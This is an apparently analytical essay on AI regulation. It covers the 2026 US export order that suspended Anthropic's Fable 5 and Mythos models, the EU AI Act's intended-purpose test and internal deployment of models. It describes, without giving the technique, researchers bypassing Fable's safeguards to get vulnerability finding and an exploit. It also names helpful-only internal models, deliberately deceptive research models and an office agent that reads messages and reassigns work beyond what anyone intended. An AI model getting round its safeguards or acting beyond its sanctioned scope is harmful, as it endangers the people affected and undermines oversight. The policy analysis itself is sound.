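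On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, the kind of notice that had stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The requirement covered foreign persons living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company could not reliably check its users' nationality at short notice, it switched both models off for everyone.

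Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) criticizes the letter for giving no details of the security concern. The company later identified the cause as a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

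The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit.

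Anthropic's tests are a strong objection if the government was worried about what Fable had revealed in the Amazon report, since attackers could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic is the company with the most to lose, but others can repeat its tests on public models. The tests are a weaker objection if the government feared that a similar bypass might later unlock the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, but it expected that somebody eventually would.

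The dispute was partly about what "able to" means. As delivered, Fable was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. The government judged it by what it might do once a user had defeated the safeguards, and by that standard Fable and Mythos are the same product.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

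The second power is a catch-all control, but the department used it much more broadly than usual. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that letters issued under this power typically restrict dealings with specific customers who may be involved in weapons programmes. This letter covered a nurse in Canada as well as an intelligence officer in Moscow. The department cited a dangerous end use, but in practice the letter worked as a capability trigger for two named products.

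It is also doubtful whether answering a question over the internet exports the model. Rozenshtein separates three things that a government might control:

| What needs a licence | Who would be affected | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign recipients of a copy, including employees who work with the weights | Foreign users can still get answers from a model on an American server |
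| Particular answers | Foreign users who request controlled technical information | Somebody must classify the answer and know who is asking |
| Any access to the running model | All foreign users | It also stops harmless use |

Existing export law fits model weights best and remote access to models worst. The bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the law to remote access. Mayer Brown observes that the bill implies legislators thought the bureau did not yet have the power to control such access.

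The government could reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing its technology, because a competitor can copy some of the model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form that a computer runs, is not an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. That reconstruction is laborious, as is distillation.

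On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the evidence and criteria behind the order. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had judged all of them by one standard. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the action and that the law did not require them to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers.

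### How the order ended

On 26 June the department allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Four days later it lifted the remaining restrictions. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which says a licence is "no longer required" for either model.

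In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests from people doing ordinary programming.

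OpenAI avoided a similar order by limiting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. Its cooperation was formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had set up a process for the government to examine developers' most advanced models for up to a month before release, and ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) notes that participation was optional. But developers had good reason to cooperate after what had happened to Anthropic.

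By December 2026, the licence requirement for Fable and Mythos and the list entry for weights were both gone. A model built for a listed weapon can still be controlled technology or software, and the department can send another letter, but developers have no published threshold for predicting when it will.

### Controlled information in a model's answers

Whether an AI model needs an export licence is a separate question from whether the information it produces does. Export rules define technical information by its content, so a design for a missile guidance system can need a licence whether an engineer or a chatbot wrote it, even if the model behind the chatbot is an ordinary commercial product that is not on any control list.

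Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* reports a Law Reform Institute test of whether public AI models produce export-controlled information. The institute worked with an expert who used to classify items for the State Department. It put plain questions to models from four leading American developers, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category of military equipment. The institute did not build anything from the answers, so the test does not establish that they were accurate enough to make a working weapon.

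The article argues that the exporter in such a case is the company that runs the model, because the person asking the question is the recipient. Civil liability for an unauthorised export does not depend on fault, so the company might be liable even if a user tricked the model. A model's developer could be responsible for information it did not know its model could produce, whereas a seller of pumps is usually responsible for a customer's weapons project only if it knows about the project or has reason to suspect it.

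Export controls generally exempt published information, and a model's answers will often only repeat what is already on the internet. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and giving those instructions privately to one user does not make them public.

A developer that wanted to apply the rules to each answer would need to know each user's nationality and location, and users can lie about both. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as an export if a South African reads it in the United States, and be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. Classifying the information can also take an expert hours, while a chatbot replies in seconds.

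Developers could instead block whole subjects. Controlled technology includes much of aerospace, advanced manufacturing and computing, so developers who did this would have to turn away many students and engineers with legitimate questions. Foreign developers without such rules could then attract those users. The article recommends strict requirements for the most dangerous technologies and looser ones for the rest, taking into account what foreign models already provide. This is more practical, but the government would have to accept that some controlled information will get out.

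The problem is easier to manage inside AI companies. Foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, but their employer knows who they are. The article suggests using the technology control plans that universities and defence firms already have, with staff screening, logs of what people ask the models, restricted access and regular audits. Employees would lose some privacy. In a German workplace, logs that identify employees would also give the works council a say in the logging.

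### Abilities that nobody knew about at release

An exporter can calculate a chip's processing performance before shipping it, and that figure won't change. Developers also test models before release, but users keep finding new ways to draw out their abilities. In Fable's case, the government learned of the bypass within three days. A list entry based on known abilities would have come too late, and one based on training compute would have provided no information about the safeguards.

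The power to inform an individual exporter works better for late discoveries, because officials can use it within hours. It is also easy to misuse, because officials can single out one company without explaining why its competitors are exempt. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could publish the technical parameters that concern it in a temporary list category. Developers would then know the standard in advance, but the parameters would probably need frequent revision.

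Acting quickly helps only while the developer controls the model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from every user in one evening because the weights were on servers it could shut off. If it had published the weights, it could not have recalled the copies in response to the letter. Export controls on weights therefore have to apply before the first transfer, when the developer knows least about what the model can do. They make the most sense for closed models that a foreign government might steal or buy, and for models that somebody has fine-tuned for a listed weapon.

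For a general model that people use over the internet, the larger problem is that export law depends on who is foreign. A criminal in Ohio can use a bypass as easily as one abroad. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls, but could regulate it better at home without stifling competition. Their claim about export controls is hard to dispute for models whose weights are already public. The terms on which Lutnick lifted the order also support their preference for domestic rules. Finding security risks, working with the government on protocols and reporting malicious activity are useful whatever the user's nationality, but an export licence could not have imposed these duties on a developer whose staff and customers were all American.

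## How does a law based on intended purpose decide what it covers?

Export authorities look at what the buyer plans to do with an item, while product safety law usually starts with what the maker says it is for. Medical device regulators have used that test for decades, and EU legislators later based the high-risk part of the AI Act on it. Courts have ruled on some hard cases involving devices, such as a product that could obviously serve a medical purpose but whose maker disclaims one.

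### A brain recorder that was not a medical device

The Dutch company BioSemi made ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition, and BioSemi did not design it for diagnosis or treatment. A rival manufacturer, Brain Products, sued and argued that BioSemi had to certify ActiveTwo as a medical device regardless of its intended use, because doctors often take such measurements (William Fry, *Advocate General Clarifies Definition of Medical Devices*).

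The rival had a good case under the wording of the law. The EU directive then in force listed the purposes that make a product a medical device. Most mentioned disease, injury or handicap, but one entry covered the "investigation, replacement or modification of the anatomy or of a physiological process" and did not mention medicine. Recording brain activity fits that entry because it is an investigation of a physiological process.

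The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless decided in BioSemi's favour in November 2012 (C-219/11). Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) reports that a product that otherwise fits the definition is outside the directive if its manufacturer does not intend a medical purpose. The judges were thinking of sports equipment, much of which measures how an organ is working. Without this limit, a pulse monitor for runners would have needed certification for no good reason. A comment in Hospital Pharmacy Europe adds that a literal reading would have covered toothbrushes and false nails.

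The German labour courts' test of objective suitability would have led to the opposite result, because a doctor could use ActiveTwo's recordings to look for signs of illness.

The court did not have to decide whether a product is a medical device when its maker implausibly denies a medical purpose, because ActiveTwo had a genuine market in research. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had written that a product that is solely medical by its very nature must count as a medical device even if its manufacturer does not describe it that way.

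### Prescription software and blank wristbands

Makers sometimes want the law to cover their products. France required software that helps doctors write prescriptions to pass national certification. Philips sold a program for intensive care and anaesthesia that warned doctors about unsuitable drugs, dangerous combinations and excessive doses. The program already carried the CE mark as a medical device, and a member state cannot normally create further obstacles for a device with that mark. Philips and the industry association Snitem therefore argued that the program was a medical device, and the Court of Justice agreed in December 2017 (C-329/16).

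The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) quotes a definition of medical devices that includes software but, as with other products, ties it to the purposes the manufacturer intends, so use in a hospital is not enough. Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe the case as the court's first on whether stand-alone software is a medical device. The program qualified because it used a patient's own data to warn about that patient's treatment. A program that only stores or transmits medical records would not qualify. The court considered it irrelevant that the software did not itself act on the human body.

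The court also allowed a product to be split, so that only the modules with a medical purpose count as devices. A hospital package can therefore need certification for its dosage warnings but not for its invoicing.

In July 2026 the court ruled against a company that also wanted medical device status, in this case for blank identification wristbands it sold to hospitals (C-427/24, *Diagramm Halbach*). The company argued that the bands reduced medication errors by helping staff identify patients correctly, according to Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device*. But it supplied them without patient information, and a blank band does not diagnose, monitor or treat anything.

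According to Osborne Clarke, the court considered the manufacturer's statements from the recipient's perspective but did not let them alone determine the intended purpose. The referring court had noticed that some manufacturers may have used the CE mark purely for marketing. According to Sidley, the assessment covers both the manufacturer's intended purpose and whether the product objectively performs a medical function.

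EU device law therefore considers what a product can do, but as a second condition alongside its intended purpose. A developer cannot turn a scheduling program into a medical device by advertising that punctual appointments save lives. ActiveTwo would still be outside the rules because, although it could measure brain activity, its maker had no medical purpose. However, the wristband ruling may make implausible denials of a medical purpose harder to defend, since it is difficult to see why a manufacturer's denial should be decisive if its claim of a medical purpose is not.

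### What counts as proof in American law

The American test also depends on intention, and the main dispute there has been about how to prove it. An older version of the federal rule required a manufacturer to supply adequate labelling if it knew customers would use its device for a purpose other than the one it was sold for. According to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*, this seemed to suggest that a company could be responsible for an unapproved use merely because it knew about it.

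The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and devices, proposed removing that provision in 2015 and did so in its *Regulations Regarding "Intended Uses"* (2021). A manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use an approved device in an unapproved way is no longer enough on its own to establish an intended use, although it can still support other evidence.

Under export law, by contrast, an exporter who knows about a buyer's weapons programme has to act on that knowledge. The difference makes sense because doctors may lawfully use a device for an unapproved purpose, and patients often benefit. If knowledge alone created a duty, a manufacturer would have to prepare labelling for each new use it read about in medical journals, and could avoid that duty by not reading them.

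The FDA can rely on much more than labels and advertisements. Besides the internal documents and product design mentioned earlier, Sidley lists the presence of a pharmacological ingredient, consumers' intent and the overall circumstances. If a company sold capsules containing a sedative as "novelty items", that description would not protect it, because hardly anyone buys a sedative as a novelty.

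### Why regulators rely on purpose

The main argument for the test is that a maker's purpose predicts fairly well how a product will be used. Companies design products, train sales staff and write instructions with a particular market in mind, and most customers use the products as intended. BioSemi's customers were researchers because BioSemi had built and advertised a research instrument.

A product's intended purpose also gives testers a standard to judge it by. A regulator cannot say whether a pulse monitor is accurate enough without knowing whether a jogger or a cardiologist will rely on it. Similarly, a 2% error rate may be fine for an AI system that sorts holiday photographs but unacceptable for one that finds tumours.

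The intended-purpose test lets the maker choose its market. A start-up can sell a sleep tracker as a lifestyle product and pay for clinical studies later, once it wants to claim that the tracker detects a disorder. The test also spares general tools such as spreadsheets. Hospitals use them widely, but spreadsheet makers would gain little from certifying their software as a medical device.

These reasons are strongest when the danger comes from trusting a claim. A patient who believes that a device detects heart disease may not see a doctor, and the maker can prevent that by not making the claim. The reasons are weaker for a product with many possible uses, because its stated purpose is a less reliable guide to what customers will do. The monitoring pressure that the German courts describe does not depend on the vendor's claims.

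### The documents that fix the purpose of an AI system

Article 3(12) of the AI Act contains the definition of intended purpose outlined earlier. A system's intended purpose includes "the specific context and conditions of use", as described in the provider's instructions, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation.

This list is narrower than the FDA's. It includes only statements the provider makes for others to rely on and documents it must prepare for the authorities, so an email between two managers about a market they do not advertise does not count. Providers still take a risk if they describe a system differently to customers and regulators, because a sentence in a brochure can count as much as one in the manual.

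Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider's description of a system's intended purpose should cover the system's functions and leave no ambiguity about its scope. A provider that sells one system for several settings should describe each setting, so that anyone can see whether any of them is high-risk.

Article 3(13) separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which lies outside the intended purpose. Such misuse does not normally make a system high-risk, but the provider of a system that is already high-risk has to consider it when managing risks.

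### From a stated purpose to a high-risk system

A product's intended purpose matters under the Act only if the product is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. An Excel attendance list that adds up absences does not do this, so the spreadsheet that German courts treated as a monitoring device would not be covered.

Article 6 then provides two routes into the high-risk category. The first is for AI in products, such as lifts and medical devices, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The system must be such a product or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment.

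The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tightened the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that shortens waiting times for a lift has no safety purpose, and the regulation exempts systems used solely to optimise performance. But if a fault in that software could open the doors between floors, it is a safety component regardless of the purpose its provider intended.

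The second route depends more heavily on purpose. Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. Point 4 deals with work. Its first half covers systems intended for recruiting and selecting people, such as the CV-sorting software that the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives as an example. The second half covers systems intended for:

- making decisions about the terms of employment, promotion or dismissal
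- allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits
- monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour

The last item closely resembles the German rule on monitoring devices but is narrower if read literally. Its wording is "monitor *and* evaluate", whereas the Bundesarbeitsgericht regards collecting information about employees as monitoring, even if no one evaluates it. The word "intended" makes a larger difference, because German judges read it as "able to", while the AI Act defines it by what the provider has in mind.

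Suppose a vendor offers its meeting software in two editions built on the same language model. One writes minutes. The other also gives each participant a score for "engagement", and the vendor advertises it to team leaders as an aid for appraisals. Only the second edition is clearly high-risk, although a team leader with the first could get similar scores by pasting the minutes into a chatbot.

The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses without new legislation, subject to conditions in the Act. This helps when a new kind of use becomes common, but someone has to notice it first.

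### The exemption for minor tasks

A system can fall under a heading in Annex III and still not be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which are also about what it is intended to do:

| The system is intended to | Possible example in a personnel department |
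|---|---|
| perform a narrow procedural task | Put CVs into a common format |
| improve the result of a human activity that is already complete | Polish the language of an appraisal that a manager has written |
| detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person reviews it properly | Flag job offers that depart from the firm's usual pay scale |
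| prepare for an assessment | Translate application letters |

As Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* points out, a provider cannot rely on any of these four conditions if the system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

A tool that evaluates how individual employees perform will therefore almost always be high-risk. The exemption is useful mainly for software that handles documents about people without evaluating those people. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

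This exception makes ability part of the test again, to a limited extent, because the Act refers to a system that "performs" profiling rather than one intended to do so. A provider therefore cannot avoid the exception by describing a ranking of applicants as preparation for an interview.

Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, but before they sell the system they must document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened this entry, so providers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system not to be high-risk. Authorities can still request the full assessment, but a union or a journalist searching the database will see only which condition the provider relied on.

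### The duties that follow

A provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make the system sufficiently accurate and secure. For systems in the employment category, the provider itself checks whether it has met these requirements. The provider therefore defines the system's purpose, classifies the system and assesses its own compliance, and national authorities supervise all three.

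Article 14 also requires human oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a tool that rates call centre staff, somebody must be able to tell when a low rating reflects a bad telephone line, and must be allowed to ignore that rating.

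Under the draft guidelines, a high-risk system used by an employer remains high-risk even if a manager takes the final decision. Arthur Cox explains that human involvement does not change the purpose and area for which a system is intended. Human oversight is itself one of the duties for high-risk systems. The Act is stricter here than Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing.

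Article 26(7) of the Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act does not take away stronger national rights, so a German employer that introduces a rating tool has to inform its staff under the Act and negotiate with the works council under German law.

### Can a provider write its way out?

A purpose test works best for products with a specific purpose. A general-purpose assistant can draft letters, summarise reports and answer questions about almost anything. Its provider may not advertise it for recruitment, but a personnel manager can still paste in fifty CVs and ask for the best five.

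Two simple ways to classify such an assistant both have bad results. Counting only the uses that the provider expressly names lets providers avoid high-risk classification by describing their products vaguely. If every possible use counts, any capable chatbot is high-risk, so one that a school buys to help with its newsletter is regulated as though it marked exams.

The Commission's draft would treat high-risk uses as part of a broadly presented system's purpose unless the provider consistently excludes them. Under the draft, evidence of that purpose would include materials that Article 3(12) doesn't name, including contracts, terms of service, usage policies, examples and the way the provider positions the product. For example, a provider might sell an assistant "for every department" while its usage policy bans using it to select job applicants. The ban would not count if the provider's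 website also showed the assistant shortlisting candidates.

The answer is therefore yes, as long as the provider intends the exclusion or at least writes as though it does. The draft's general principles do not require technical blocks, so the exclusion can apply even if the assistant still ranks the CVs when asked. An employer that uses it this way in breach of the provider's terms may take on the provider's obligations.

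A provider that clearly specifies that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one also avoids a duty to help others comply. Article 25 normally requires the original provider to help a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one. The July 2026 amendment spelled out that this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and technical access for testing. If the provider is exempt, the company that takes on the obligations may have to meet them without help from the people who know the system best.

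### Objections to the Commission's reading

The Commission's approach can be challenged on the wording of the Act. Article 3(12) refers to a use "as specified" in the provider's information. A brochure that never mentions recruitment does not obviously specify that use, but the Commission deems the intended purpose to include it, particularly where it is feasible and foreseeable given the system's capabilities. This moves the test towards capability, although legislators put purpose in the definition.

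Article 25 gives this objection some support. It deals with people who change the purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", that was not high-risk before. Legislators evidently expected some general-purpose systems to fall outside the high-risk category. The Commission can reply that systems whose providers properly exclude high-risk uses will still fall outside it.

The problem with that reply is that a provider can hardly test an assistant for every use in eight areas, so most will presumably exclude all of them. The assistants on the market would then do the same things as before, with longer terms of use. The rule would still have some effect, because a provider that wanted to attract personnel departments would have to either meet the requirements or stop advertising to them. It would have much less effect on customers who would use the assistant for an excluded purpose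 without any advertising.

The opposite reading is worse, however. If a provider could keep a system out of the high-risk category by not mentioning high-risk uses, it could sell to personnel departments by hinting at the use and keeping its marketing vague. If the provider has to state in writing whether the system is meant for such uses, the customer at least knows who is responsible.

Business lawyers have criticised the draft's overall breadth. Osborne Clarke thinks it would bring more AI in regulated products into the high-risk category than companies may have assumed, because the Commission interprets the condition about conformity assessments broadly. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) describes intended purpose as generally the key criterion in the draft, so disputes about how to establish it affect most of the document.

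The guidelines are also late. They were due on 2 February 2026, six months before the high-risk rules were supposed to apply, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. There was still no final version in early December 2026, so providers have to plan their documentation around a non-binding draft.

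### A ban based on purpose or ability

In the same July amendment, legislators stopped relying only on the provider's purpose for one kind of harm. They banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Under the new Article 5(1a), a provider may not sell a system if producing such material is its intended purpose. That covers apps that advertise "undressing" people in photographs. The ban also covers a general image generator if its design, training, capabilities or functions make such images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them.

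To meet the second condition, the provider needs technical measures, such as filters that check requests and finished images, and not just a sentence in the terms of service. It has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around these measures and correct misuse that it observes or that others report. The draft guidelines would require much less of the provider of an assistant that excludes recruitment.

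The rule is still not a pure capability trigger. A provider may build a model able to produce realistic nudes, and the European Union's explanatory recitals expressly protect the development of such capabilities, but the provider may not sell the system without adequate safeguards. The words "without significant technical modification" also mean that a system is not judged by what an expert could make of it after rebuilding it. Many capability rules leave that question open.

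For deployers, the ban depends only on purpose. A designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues does not violate the ban, even if the company that sold the generator does.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk duties described above are not yet in force. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed that date by sixteen months. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products by a year.

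| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models, which depend on capability |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, except those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, including employment |
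| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I |

IAPP reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Providers that follow the EU's harmonised standards are presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

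Many systems will remain outside the high-risk rules for longer. Under the amended Article 111, those rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

Under the recitals, a single lawful sale before the deadline exempts later copies of the same type and model from the new requirements. A vendor could launch a tool for rating staff in November 2027 and keep selling it for years without meeting those requirements, provided it did not significantly change the design. That condition may be hard to meet with AI because vendors keep replacing the underlying models, and the amendment does not say whether switching to a better model counts as a significant change.

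The exception covers "operators", which include deployers as well as providers. An employer using the older rating tool would therefore not have to inform its staff under Article 26(7) either. A German works council could still insist on negotiating over the tool, because co-determination law has no exception for older products.

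## What does an intended-purpose test miss, and can it be repaired?

Under the AI Act, a provider decides before the first sale whether its system is high-risk, based on the system's intended purpose. That decision can turn out wrong when customers find new uses or when an AI agent takes steps nobody planned. A developer that keeps a system for its own staff may never make the decision.

### When a customer finds a new use

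Suppose the firm with the meeting software has used it for a year only to take minutes. A team leader then asks it who contributed least, and by the next round of appraisals several managers are doing the same. The firm is now using AI to evaluate its workers, a use on the Act's high-risk list, but the provider's documents still describe a tool for taking minutes.

One of the Act's two relevant provisions, Article 3(13), covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can result from human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, the maker of CV-sorting software can foresee that a busy recruiter will reject everyone ranked below the top ten without reading their CVs, and can design the software to make that harder.

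The maker of the meeting software may also foresee that managers will use it to rate their staff. But if the maker has properly excluded that use, the system isn't high-risk and the maker doesn't have to manage the risk. Article 3(13) therefore improves products that the purpose test already covers but does little about the ones it misses.

Under Article 25, the customer can become the provider by changing the system's purpose. The firm would then have to document the meeting software, manage its risks and check its accuracy as if the firm had built it.

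It is fair to put the duty on whoever decided to change the system's purpose, but here it is hard to tell when anyone made that decision. A company-wide instruction to use transcripts in appraisals would clearly change the purpose, and a single question from one team leader probably would not. The Act does not specify how much use between these two cases would be enough to change it. The managers are also unlikely to become providers of the model under the separate rules on modification, described in CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, because they have not altered it.

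Article 25 also gives the firm a reason not to examine its own use of the system too closely, because admitting the change would bring obligations it could hardly meet without the vendor's help. If it says nothing, it probably won't be caught. The vendor may be able to see the prompts on its servers, but many business customers expect it not to read them, and employees may learn only that their appraisals have got worse.

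The best repair is probably a lighter duty triggered by actual use. An employer that starts using AI output in appraisals, hiring or dismissals would have to record this and tell the people affected, whatever purpose the vendor sold the software for. Complying would be easy, so employers would have less reason to hide the use, and employees who knew about it could complain. The duty would still begin only when the use does, and a manager acting alone could ignore it.

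Legislators could also require vendors to act on misuse they learn about, as they did in July 2026 for image generators that can produce sexual images of people without their consent. For office software, such a duty would have to cover only reported misuse, because vendors would otherwise have to search their customers' documents for misuse.

### Systems that never go on sale

AI developers also use their own systems, sometimes including unreleased models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment and explain why it can be riskier than a public release. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. They may also let a system change the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. Outsiders see none of this, so no customer complaints or independent research findings alert a regulator.

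How far the AI Act covers a developer's internal use of its own AI is disputed. The Act's definition of "putting into service" an AI *system* includes supplying it for the provider's own use, which Kwon and Casper read as covering internal deployment. The duties for general-purpose *models* depend on placing the model on the market. But under Recital 97, a developer that builds its model into a system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market.

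The law firm Weil reads the same recital as generally excluding purely internal models from the Act, provided they are not essential for supplying a product or service and do not affect individuals' rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

Weil's first condition could exclude a lot. Kwon and Casper cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. If an unreleased model writes most of the code behind a commercial product, it is hard to call that model inessential. The developer could reply that it would have supplied the same product without the model, but later.

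Even if the Act applies, regulators learn less about models that companies use only internally. Under the EU's code of practice, developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Kwon and Casper explain that for a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures and reports of serious incidents.

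California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more directly. Both require large developers to send regulators quarterly confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines that word. Developers can retrain a model and give it new tools several times within a quarter, and they largely decide which changes are big enough to disclose.

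Kwon and Casper discuss the option of basing duties on what a system does instead of how its developer describes it. A duty could apply if the organisation relies on the system for consequential work, or if the system has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. For example, a company could have duties for a coding agent that 500 engineers depend on and that can change software customers are using, even if the company describes the agent as an experiment.

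Kwon and Casper do not fully endorse this option, noting that it relies on companies' own reports, which regulators cannot easily check. A threshold based on the total computing power a model uses internally would be easier to verify, but it may not reflect the risk. A model that summarises millions of customer emails could cross the threshold long before one that rewrites security software over a weekend.

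Looking at what systems do is still the better way to repair the test, because access rights and user lists leave records. An inspector can more easily establish whether an agent could change live software than whether the head of research regarded it as an experiment. But the inspector first has to know that the agent exists. New York's registration requirement identifies developers but not the systems they run internally, so inspectors may learn about those systems only from employees who are willing to report problems.

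### The case for exempting research

The AI Act has two research exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service.

There are good reasons to exempt both research and testing from oversight duties. Safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave on purpose, for example to find out whether their methods can detect it. If each such model needed the paperwork of a commercial product, universities and small teams would build fewer of them. Testing also shows developers what safeguards a model needs, so a rule that made testing expensive could leave them knowing less about the models they release. Similarly, the 2013 control on intrusion software threatened to stop researchers from reporting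 security flaws.

Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line could discourage useful experiments, and that companies have legitimate trade secrets. But they read Article 2(6) narrowly, as covering a model built to study how models work but not the use of AI to speed up the development of commercial models.

The case for an exemption also depends on the experiment staying in the laboratory. A university that trains a small deceptive model and deletes it a week later puts hardly anyone outside at risk. Testing a model that can break into computers and may be connected to the internet puts outsiders at greater risk.

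### Agents that choose their own methods

A person who gives an AI agent a goal may not know how the agent pursues it, whereas a person who uses a chatbot for something new at least knows what they asked it to do. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Act does not define agents separately, so the ordinary rules for AI systems apply to them.

Suppose an employer asks an office agent to even out the workload in a team. The agent reads everyone's messages, works out who is slow and moves tasks to other people. Allocating tasks based on individual behaviour is on the high-risk list, but neither the vendor nor the employer intended the agent to do this. The case also does not fit the definition of foreseeable misuse well, because nobody misused the agent.

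Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider should start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They also discuss enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the model. An agent with no access to messages cannot rate the people who wrote them, whatever method it uses. This repair makes the main thing to check the agent's access instead of its purpose.

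It works only if the inventory is right. In 2026, several AI developers learned that models they were testing could reach much more than they had thought.

### Models under test in other companies' systems

Before releasing a model, developers test its ability to attack computers, usually without some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. They want the model to attack, but only targets set up for the test.

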